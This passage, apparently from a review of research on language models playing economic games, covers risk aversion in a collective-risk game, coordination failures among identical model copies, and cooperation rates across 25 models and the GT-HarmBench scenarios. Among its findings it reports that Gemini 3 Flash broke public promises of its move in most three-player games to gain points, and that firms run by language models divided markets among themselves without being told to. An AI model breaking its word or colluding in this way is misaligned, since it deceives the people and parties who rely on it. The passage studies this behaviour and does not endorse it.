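This is about 0.49 for a 30% risk and 0.85 for a 10% risk, so a square-root player would pay at 30% but not at 10%. A γ of 0.85 is extreme. Someone that risk-averse would accept less than half a unit for certain instead of a coin toss for 40 units or nothing.

No value of γ can explain paying when *p* is zero, because the players then keep their remaining units whether or not they reach the target, and a payment helps nobody. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about as much as it did at other risk levels. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, so its payments depended on whether there was any risk, but not on how large the risk was.

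### Caution, habit or confusion?

The main prompt may have encouraged payment. It called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and mentioned the equal share twice, without giving the players a goal of their own. Huynh and colleagues removed the loaded words, but most models still paid at zero risk. The payments changed more when the researchers also told the players that only their own final cash payoff mattered:

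| Average payment with this goal | *p* = 0 | 10% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite now behaved like extremely risk-averse players, who pay almost nothing when there is no danger and a full equal share when there is a little. This is the study's best evidence for risk aversion, though a habit of paying that share whenever there is any danger would produce the same payments. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to weighing the risk, and its payments no longer suggest strong risk aversion.

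The flat payments don't seem to come from misunderstanding the averages. In separate questions during the game, Huynh and colleagues asked one player to compare paying an equal share and reaching the target with paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna identified the option with the higher average payoff 100%, 99% and 84% of the time. When the risk was 10%, they nearly always said that paying nothing was better on average, yet the same players paid about 20 units. A very risk-averse player could do both without contradiction. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 were right less than half the time.

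Two other patterns are hard to call cautious. Copies of Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 108, short of the target. They reached it in only 2 of 110 games. When the risk was 90%, each player saved 2 units this way but had a 90% chance of losing its remaining 22. Grok 4.20's groups reached the target in about the seventh round on average, then paid in another 13 units per player when there was no longer any risk of loss.

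The researchers also placed one model among five programmed partners. When the partners always paid 4, the target was certain to be met by the sixth round at the latest, but after that Qwen3-235B still paid another 8.1 units on average and Grok 4.20 another 16.2. Risk aversion can't explain these extra payments, because the result was already settled and there was no risk left to reduce. Arithmetic mistakes might explain some of them, because the players had to add up the pool themselves.

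These results come from one game and five models, and Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the selfish goal. Still, they varied the risk while keeping the rest of the game the same, which GAMA-Bench doesn't do.

### Caution about the other players

A player can also be cautious specifically about what others will do. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) study this as strategic risk aversion in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. A strategically risk-averse player prefers choices that still work well if others don't behave as expected. This differs from pessimism, which means expecting others to behave badly, because the player's expectations may be accurate.

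In Qu and colleagues' definition, the player imagines an adversary who can change the other players' probabilities of making each choice. The adversary tries to lower the player's average payoff, but incurs a penalty that grows as the changed probabilities move away from the expected ones. The value of a choice is the lowest total of average payoff and penalty that the adversary can achieve:

min over *q* of [average payoff under *q* + (1/τ) × KL(*q*, *p*)].

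Here *p* is how the player expects the others to behave, *q* is the adversary's altered version of *p*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. τ (tau) sets the degree of caution. When τ is near zero, changes are penalised so heavily that the player uses the ordinary average. As τ grows without limit, the player considers only the worst the others could do and picks the choice with the best guaranteed result, which is called a security strategy.

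At the bar, this player goes only if the chance of finding room is above 1/(1 + e^(−5τ)), which is 62% for a τ of 0.1 and 92% for a τ of 0.5. The security strategy is to always stay home, which is close to what GPT-4 Turbo did. But ordinary risk aversion leads to the same behaviour, because the other players are the only source of risk. To separate the two, an experimenter could replace the crowd with a machine that fills the bar with a known probability. A player who dislikes gambles would still stay home at some chances of room above 50%, while one who is cautious only about other players would go at any chance above 50%.

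Strategic risk aversion doesn't explain the rest of GPT-4 Turbo's play. Switching to the costly dish gains a player 4 units whatever the others order, and higher bids are safer in the auction.

Strategic risk aversion also doesn't make players isolated. Qu and colleagues prove that in certain games with a shared reward and private costs, players contribute more as they become more strategically risk-averse. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for effort. Without strategic risk aversion, each supplies on average a third of the force needed, so together they fall short. With more of it, each pushes harder in case the other doesn't. For two-player games, they also prove that enough strategic risk aversion limits free-riding, since a player who depends entirely on a partner has the most to lose if that partner stops.

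This works because a robot's effort matters more when its partner does less. But in GAMA-Bench's public goods game, a contributed token returns 0.2 tokens to its giver however much the others give, so a self-interested player should contribute nothing at any level of strategic caution.

In the collective-risk game, the two kinds of caution can have opposite effects. A player who fears the disaster has a reason to pay even when the risk is low. A player who is extremely cautious about the others has a reason to pay nothing, because if the others don't pay, one player's 40 units can't reach the target of 120 and are wasted. A more moderate player who still hoped to reach the target might pay extra in case somebody stopped paying.

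Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's copies did neither. They nearly always paid exactly 2 units per round, so their groups reached the 120-unit target with no surplus. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six copies with Qwen3-235B, which tends to stop paying before the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which usually paid slightly more than they needed to, had enough surplus to cover the same partner's missing payment.

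## Can models coordinate without talking?

Players who can't talk may need to make the same choice, as in the stag hunt, or different choices, as in the bar game. Language models are usually much better at making the same choice. Copies of a model can fail to choose differently even when each one is trying to take the others into account, so this failure alone doesn't show that they play in isolation.

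### Failing to take turns

The early finding that models coordinate badly comes from Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in six families of two-player games. A model's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had played to its advantage. GPT-4 averaged 0.99 in games where one outcome is best for both players, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.80 in "biased" games, which include battle of the sexes, the older name for Bach or Stravinsky.

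Part of that gap comes from the scoring. In battle of the sexes, when both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. Two players who always match and alternate between their favourites average 8.5 points each, or 0.85 of the 10-point maximum, and no pair can average more.

But GPT-4 also played the game badly, because it kept choosing its own favourite. When Akata and colleagues paired it with a simple program that alternated between the two options, the players matched in five of the ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35, but each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had alternated too. GPT-4 still didn't take turns when the researchers changed the labels, currencies or cover stories.

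GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's alternating moves from the fifth round when it was playing, and from the third when it was only observing the same game. The researchers then had it predict its partner's move before each of its own choices, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompting, GPT-4 alternated from the fifth round, and the players made matching choices in 80% of rounds.

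The prompt also helped when the partners were human. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the version that predicted first coordinated more often in battle of the sexes and earned more points. Their scores in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed.

Even without the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes responded to its partner. When the partner chose their own favourite every time, GPT-4 matched them in six of the ten rounds. But it didn't reciprocate when a partner took turns.

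### Why identical players collide

Suppose two copies of a model each choose between two options, and the goal is to choose differently. If nothing distinguishes the copies, both choose the first option with the same probability *p*. They differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. If the goal is to match, however, they can do so every time by setting *p* to 0 or 1.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general version of this limit. If *N* players choose independently among *K* options with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different options is at most

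(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

Two identical players choosing among eight options pick different ones with a probability of at most 7/8. In the main test, two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. In the version where they have to divide the work, they get nothing from a step in which they choose the same target. The fastest possible finish is four steps, and identical players can achieve it with a probability of at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. A more intelligent model or a better shared prompt can't raise this limit, because the players need something that differs between them.

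Randomness helps models coordinate a little without talking. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so copies with the same prompt tend to make the same choice. In Huang and colleagues' bar game, Llama 3.1 70B scored 6.7 at temperature 0 and 64.2 at temperature 1. Ten players would score 6.7 if they all went to the bar in four of the 20 rounds and all stayed home in the other 16. As a group, they would earn an average of 40 points per round, less than if they had all stayed home every round. The rules, payoffs and model were the same at both temperatures, so a fixed attitude to risk can't explain the difference.

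Huang and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on GPT-3.5 in most of their games. Temperature is also an unreliable way to coordinate players, because players who randomise independently often miss the right attendance.

Labels work far better, as Yuan and colleagues found with copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. These are the percentages of runs in which two copies divided up all eight targets in time:

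| Difference between the copies' prompts | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| Named "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Named "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The copies in this experiment also had instructions to work out a division of labour and take the part that fitted their role. The labels had no effect without these instructions. Copies named Leader and Follower that reasoned in the ordinary way never finished in time at temperature 0, because neither name indicates which ball to pick up. Raising the temperature helped them a little, but made them worse at tasks where both had to choose the same target.

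The same problem affects simple computer programs. *LoopBench* (2025) arranges agents in a ring, where each chooses between two colours and tries to differ from its neighbours. Its comparisons leave out deterministic greedy rules, which provably fail when every position in the ring looks the same.

### Copies who know that they are copies

According to the idea of superrationality, a player who knows that the other player reasons in the same way can predict the other's move by examining its own reasoning. Sinishaw and colleagues tested this with 13 models. Copies of the same model played each game only once, without messages or any history. The researchers told each copy that its counterpart was running on the same model and instructed it to maximise its own reward.

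Each copy gave a probability for every option, and the researchers calculated the pair's average total payoff. They scaled it so that 1 is the best possible total, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the total at the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy.

This baseline can be easy to beat. In one of their examples, a version of battle of the sexes, matching pays one player 3 and the other 2. The mixed equilibrium pays each player 1.2 on average, while two players who toss coins average 1.25 each.

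The two strongest models did much better than that. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven scored game types. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three (the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and battle of the sexes). Having ten options instead of two made little difference to most models.

The other 11 models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Some of them, such as Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, matched well, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game. But when players had to choose different options, Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5. If players earn a fixed reward for differing and nothing for matching, a score that low means they differed less than half as often as players choosing at random.

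GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same type of game. If both copies assign the same probabilities to the options, and every way of choosing different options has the same payoff, they can't do better than choosing evenly at random, which scores 0. Something must therefore have differed between the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. A capable model could have used its player number, or its position in the payoff table, to decide who should take which option.

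Larger groups did worse. Each game had two teams of two or three copies, and only the number of members choosing each option mattered. With two options, every model beat the baseline when each team had to get enough members to choose the right one, but at least eight of the 11 models fell below it when the teams had to coordinate with each other or avoid crowding the same resource. With three options, nearly all the scores were below the baseline, mostly between −0.07 and −0.26.

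Sinishaw and colleagues measured this decline only in the small models, because they left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games to save money. It is still unknown how well the models that did best in the two-player games would coordinate in a group of six.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy can also backfire. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, may guess which it is. Both gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which leaves them with a certain gain of 5. She can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but the players haven't agreed on what it means.

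As Alice, GPT-5.2 initially showed Bob the animal about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy of it, it did so only about 5% of the time, and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw. Because the light was on for both cats and dogs, it gave Bob no information, and the players would average 0 points if he guessed. GPT-5.2 acted as if its copies shared a natural code, but it didn't use one consistently.

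Stronger models didn't reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B usually chose the safe option, showing the animal, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light every time. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Competing for a limited resource

Spreading out might be easier over many rounds, because players can see what happened and adjust. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* tested this with groups of three or four agents over 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, every agent chose whether to request a unit of a resource such as energy, and only one or two units were available. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, or held back when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. Holding back was therefore risky, unlike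 staying home in GAMA-Bench.

The agents could see recent demand but couldn't exchange messages. The study compared them with players who request a unit at random, with a probability equal to the number of units divided by the number of players. With four players and two units, each player has a 50% chance of requesting one. Requests exceed the supply when three or four players ask, which happens in 31.25% of rounds.

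The models overloaded the system more often than this. The rate was 53.8% for a group of smaller models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and 72.5% for a group of larger ones, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper presents this as evidence that smarter agents can do worse together, but acknowledges that the 43 runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents.

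A statistical method sorted the 154 agents into three groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds in which they made a request | Rounds in which they added to an overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% |

The members of these groups, which the paper calls "tribes", came from separate runs and never formed alliances. The personality prompts also explain much of the sorting. Of the agents told they were optimistic, 73% ended up in the group that made the most requests, while 58% of those told they were cautious ended up in the group that made the fewest. When three agents competed for one unit, groups of optimists overloaded the system in 89% of rounds. Groups of cautious agents did so in 25%, about the same as random players.

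The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with these groups. An overload among four agents requires at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds are overloaded, the average agent must contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the runs with four large models belong to the "Aggressive" group, whose average is only 20.6%.

The paper suggests that the models overloaded the system because they reasoned alike and made similar choices. In theory, if each pair of choices among *N* players has a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of total demand is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the players chose independently. With ten players, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the variance.

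But in groups where every agent had the same personality, their choices were almost uncorrelated. The study's measure of diversity was between 2.88 and 2.98, out of a maximum of 3 for three agents. Agents that request a unit in most rounds will often overload the system even if each decides independently, so excessive demand is a simpler explanation for the worst results among these groups.

### Are the models isolated?

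A model might coordinate badly because it can't predict the others, because nothing distinguishes it from them, or because it doesn't care what they do. Yuan and colleagues' experiments give the clearest evidence about copies. In one, when two copies of Qwen3.5-35B read the available targets from the same list, they completed 96.7% of the tasks that required choosing the same target, but only 40.7% of those that required dividing the targets up.

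The researchers then reversed the list for one copy. Success fell to 0% when the copies had to match and rose to 94.7% when they had to divide the targets, because each copy tended to pick the first item on its own list. Reversing a list doesn't make a model better at predicting others or more concerned about them, so the copies had originally failed to divide the targets mainly because there was no difference between them.

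Asking the copies to predict each other helped less. Their predictions were more than 90% accurate when both had to choose the same target, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones. Because the copies think alike, each may expect the other to take the red ball and switch to the blue one, which makes both predictions wrong.

The copies could complete the task only together, so indifference doesn't explain these collisions either. GPT-4's play in battle of the sexes is closer to indifference, since it predicted its partner's moves and didn't act on them. But it gave up 35 points by ignoring its predictions, and prompting it to predict first changed its behaviour. Its play is better described as a failure to use what it could work out about its partner than as a lack of interest in the partner's choices.

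In GAMA-Bench's bar game, copies of GPT-4 Turbo have no assigned roles to help them decide who should go. Their low attendance could come from trouble coordinating, but also from caution or a wrong belief about the crowd. GAMA-Bench can't separate these explanations.

### Playing with different partners

Replacing one copy with a different model can remove the symmetry that makes spreading out difficult. When Yuan and colleagues did this with models that reasoned in the ordinary way, the success rates were:

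| Players | Dividing the targets | Choosing the same target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Two copies of Gemma 4 26B | 48.7% | 100% |
| Two copies of Qwen3.5-9B | 45.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma 4 26B | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7% | 78.0% |

Both mixed pairs divided the targets slightly better than the best pair of copies, but the differences were within the margin of error. Giving two copies of Qwen3.5-35B different ways of reasoning produced a larger gain. When one copy reasoned in the ordinary way and the other first predicted its partner's move, they divided the targets successfully 97.3% of the time, but the rate was only 74.0% when the copies swapped methods.

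Self-play can also make a model look better at coordinating than it is. In the game with the cat and the dog, Gemini 3 Pro always used a lit lamp to mean "cat", so two copies interpreted it the same way, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning described its own interpretation as the usual or natural one. Mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

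Even two players based on the same model may fail to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that specified how both players should act. The two halves of one program usually worked well together, but scores dropped when the researchers combined halves from two programs written separately by the same model. Many programs relied on arbitrary rules, such as alphabetical order, that differed from one program to the next.

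A self-play score therefore can't predict how a model will do in a mixed group, and it can be too low or too high. A model whose copies all crowd the bar on the same nights might do well among players with different habits. In divide the dollar, ten copies that each bid 10 golds get a perfect score, but if one of them faced nine players who bid 11, the bids would total 109 and nobody would receive anything.

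## Do models put their own payoff first in social dilemmas?

Selfishness is easier to detect in a social dilemma than in a coordination game, because helping the group lowers the player's own payoff. In studies from 2025 and 2026, some models cooperate in most rounds, others almost never do, and several look generous in one study and selfish in another.

### Twenty-five models, from 1.5% to 71.5%

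The widest comparison, from 2026, covers 25 models from seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The models played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games form a "cooperation" category: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, the diner's dilemma, the El Farol bar, and a commons game in which players can destroy a shared resource by taking too much of it.

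The 16 cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs. The nine stronger ones played only the programs. One program always betrays, for example, and another, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The models made the cooperative choice this often:

| Developer | Cheaper models | Stronger models, against programs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
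| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Others | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4%; Ministral 14B: 37.5%; DeepSeek R1: 36.6%; DeepSeek V3: 31.0%; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% | None |

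The most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least. The models' scores varied much less in other skills, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean for coordination and 11% for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing two-thirds of the average. The study concludes that models converge on "competitive rationality" because they learn it from similar texts, and diverge on cooperation because each developer trains its models differently afterwards. Its data can't confirm that this later training causes the differences in cooperation.

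According to the study, the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, but this holds mostly for Anthropic. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Anthropic's lead is partly due to the opponents its models faced, since its four most cooperative models played only against programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which faced the full set of opponents, came fourth among the 16 cheaper models.

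Newer models are not steadily more selfish either. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each generation, while OpenAI's Mini models cooperated less. The study reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano and leaves out the newer GPT-5.4, whose rate was 48.4%. Among Google's larger models, the rate fell by about 20 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro.

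These rates combine the three public goods games with the other games in the category, including the bar game, where neither going nor staying home is clearly cooperative. Trust appears to be a separate tendency from cooperation. In the basic trust game, one player sends tokens, the organiser triples them, and the recipient decides how many to return. Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated but scored 0.59 for trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's models averaged 0.57, Google's 0.44 and OpenAI's 0.40.

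The study also has a "risk" category, but it doesn't measure risk aversion in the economist's sense. The category's main game is chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do terribly if neither gives way. A player might give way because it dislikes gambles or because it believes the other player will stand firm.

### The last round

In the last round of a repeated game, self-interested players have no future cooperation to protect. The prompts told the models how many rounds they would play, so a comparison of the last two rounds helps to separate strategy from generosity:

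| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 played like self-interested players who plan ahead. GPT-5 Nano betrayed its opponents from the start, which looks more selfish but can earn much less. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points and mutual betrayal pays each 1, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always betraying earns 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until the last round and then betraying earns 32. So a model that chooses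 the move with the higher immediate payoff in every round, as GPT-5 Nano nearly did, can reduce its own total.

The Claude models' cooperation depended on what their opponents did. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a betrayal. This is close to tit-for-tat, and a player who responds so strongly to its opponent isn't isolated. GPT-5 Nano is closer to an isolated player, since it cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after betrayal. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a betrayal (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

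The study interprets last-round cooperation as a sign that Anthropic's training has made cooperation a goal in itself. But a model can also cooperate in the last round because it ignores the round number. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found this in Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 models, which played a repeated public goods game. They gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, yet they didn't cut their contributions in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly responded to the last round, because its cooperation fell by almost half. For the other Claude models, the choices alone can't rule out either explanation.

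### Knowing which choice pays

To put its own payoff first, a model must work out which choice gives it the higher payoff. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this in 12 open-weight models using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both players with nothing, but in a modified version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. A self-interested player should therefore reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it.

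Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason at length changed its behaviour at about 40 points. Two moved part of the way towards that threshold, two moved in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. When one of these models accepts a low offer or rejects a high one, that is weak evidence of generosity or spite.

The same study included a public goods game for four players with 20 points each. Every contributed point returned 0.4 points to each player, so the giver lost 0.6 points and the group gained 0.6 overall. People typically start by giving about half of their points and then give less. In the first round, eight of the 11 models with usable results gave close to the human average, but none matched what people gave by the end. Teo's Qwen models also differed from people, as their contributions stayed flat or rose.

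Some apparent cooperation depended on details that shouldn't matter. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. This was an extreme case. Changes to presentation alone affected behaviour in eight of 71 comparisons, while changes to content, such as moral language or a selfish persona, affected it in 56 of 111.

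### High-stakes stories with games inside them

Most of these experiments present the game explicitly, but Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, put games inside stories about dangerous uses of AI. They started with a catalogue of 1,612 risks and had GPT-5.1 pick out the risks involving several parties, match them to two-player games, write the stories and grade the results. This left 1,535 stories.

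In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Each side would gain by building weapons while the other holds back, but both would be worse off if both built them than if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to build the weapons.

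The main test used 15 models, with copies of the same model on both sides. A pair succeeded if its two choices gave the highest possible total payoff, and this happened in 61% of cases. *GT-HarmBench* had reported a similar figure, 62%, in an earlier version with 2,009 stories. The remaining 39% are failures, but many of them have nothing to do with selfishness:

| Game | Stories | Pairs with the best total | What a failure suggests |
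| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | At least one player took a higher payoff at the other's expense |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | At least one player stood firm |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | At least one player doubted the other |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | The players chose different options |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | The players chose different options |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | – |

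Prisoner's dilemmas account for about 44% of the failures. Another 42% come from the stag hunt, the coordination game and battle of the sexes, where even selfish players would do better by coordinating their choices. Pairs in battle of the sexes did slightly worse than if both players had tossed coins, which would have produced a match half the time.

In the coordination game, models succeeded partly because they tended to choose the first option listed. When the stories gave numerical payoffs, pairs matched 85% of the time, but this fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues randomised the order of the options. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, so they relied more on the content of the stories.

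A model's results in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt reveal more together than separately:

| Model | Both cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Both chose the stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved like a self-interested player who trusts others to follow their own interests. It betrayed its partner when doing so raised its own payoff, and cooperated when that benefited both players. Grok 4.1 Fast seems self-interested but wary, because it usually took the safe option even when both players would have gained from the risky one.

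GPT-5.2's results are harder to explain, because it was more willing to give up its own payoff for its partner than to rely on that partner in the stag hunt. A player who wanted the highest combined payoff but doubted its partner would cooperate might behave this way. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the combined payoff whatever the partner does, whereas hunting a stag alone lowers it.

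### Cooperation falls when the payoffs are visible

The original stories describe the consequences in words. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs, models chose the best total payoff 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and reached a Nash equilibrium 7.7 points more often. Most of the change came from a few models, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, which chose the best total 15 to 30 points less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

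When the researchers removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, pairs reached the Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect, 91% of the time on average. Recent models also tend to defect in CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark of four social dilemmas.

Formal games may prompt models to reason selfishly, and the models' written reasoning gives this interpretation some support. In 12,255 samples from four models, talk of maximising payoffs was 27 points more common when the two players fell short of the best total, and concern for total welfare was 21 points more common when they achieved it.

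But removing the story also removes the people affected who aren't players, and there are many of them in an arms race or a case of medical malpractice. A model may accept limits on weapons to protect civilians without caring about the rival's payoff. The payoff isn't really the model's own, either. In the weapons story, a model that gives it up sacrifices a minister's interests.

### The same models change places

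Seven models appear in both the 25-model study and GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, and their reputations for cooperation often reverse:

| Model | Cooperative choices in the 25-model study | Pairs that both cooperated in the stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 84% |
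| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

The first column counts individual choices, while the second counts only pairs in which both members cooperate. This makes the increase for the two GPT-5 models even more striking.

Repetition probably explains much of the drop for the Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of a longer game, and a story with a single decision resembles that round. The GPT-5 models seem to respond more to wording. They betray in games without a story and cooperate in stories, but they cooperate less when the stories include numbers. Of the seven models, only the two Claude models cooperated most of the time both with and without a story.

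### Gaining without harming the group

Players can pursue their own payoff without making the group worse off. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested models in games where each player publicly promised a move before choosing one. In groups of three, Gemini 3 Flash broke its promise 68% of the time. In 40% of all cases, it gained by breaking its promise and the group was no worse off. In another 22%, it gained at the group's expense.

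Cooperation can also be a way to earn more. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two games in which restraint by everyone raises everyone's payoff. In the first, players bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each receives a share proportional to their bid. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two players, a player who bids *x* against a rival's *y* earns

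2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

At the Nash equilibrium, each player bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. The low bids are hard to sustain because either player can gain by raising theirs. Against a rival who bids 0.1, the best bid is about 0.35, which earns about 1.21, while the rival earns about 0.35.

The agents told to maximise only their payoff in the current round played the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their choices slowly, and their final choices depended on their initial ones.

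The agents cooperated clearly under a third prompt, which said that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, made a "low-bid cooperation state" the goal, and advised players to match low bids and punish high ones. They then came close to the best possible total. Yao and colleagues treat this as a tendency to cooperate, but the agents were doing what the prompt recommended. GAMA-Bench's evidence of self-interest has the same weakness.

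There is some evidence that models cooperate without such advice. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without being told to.

### A formula for fairness

The second game is Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In the two-player version, a firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x*(15 − *x* − *y*). Each firm produces 5 and earns 25 at the Nash equilibrium, but both would earn about 28.1 if each produced 3.75.

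Two agents began at 5. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. Yao and colleagues explain this by supposing that each agent maximises

own payoff + θ × (the others' estimated payoffs) − (γ/2) × (the squared differences between its action and theirs).

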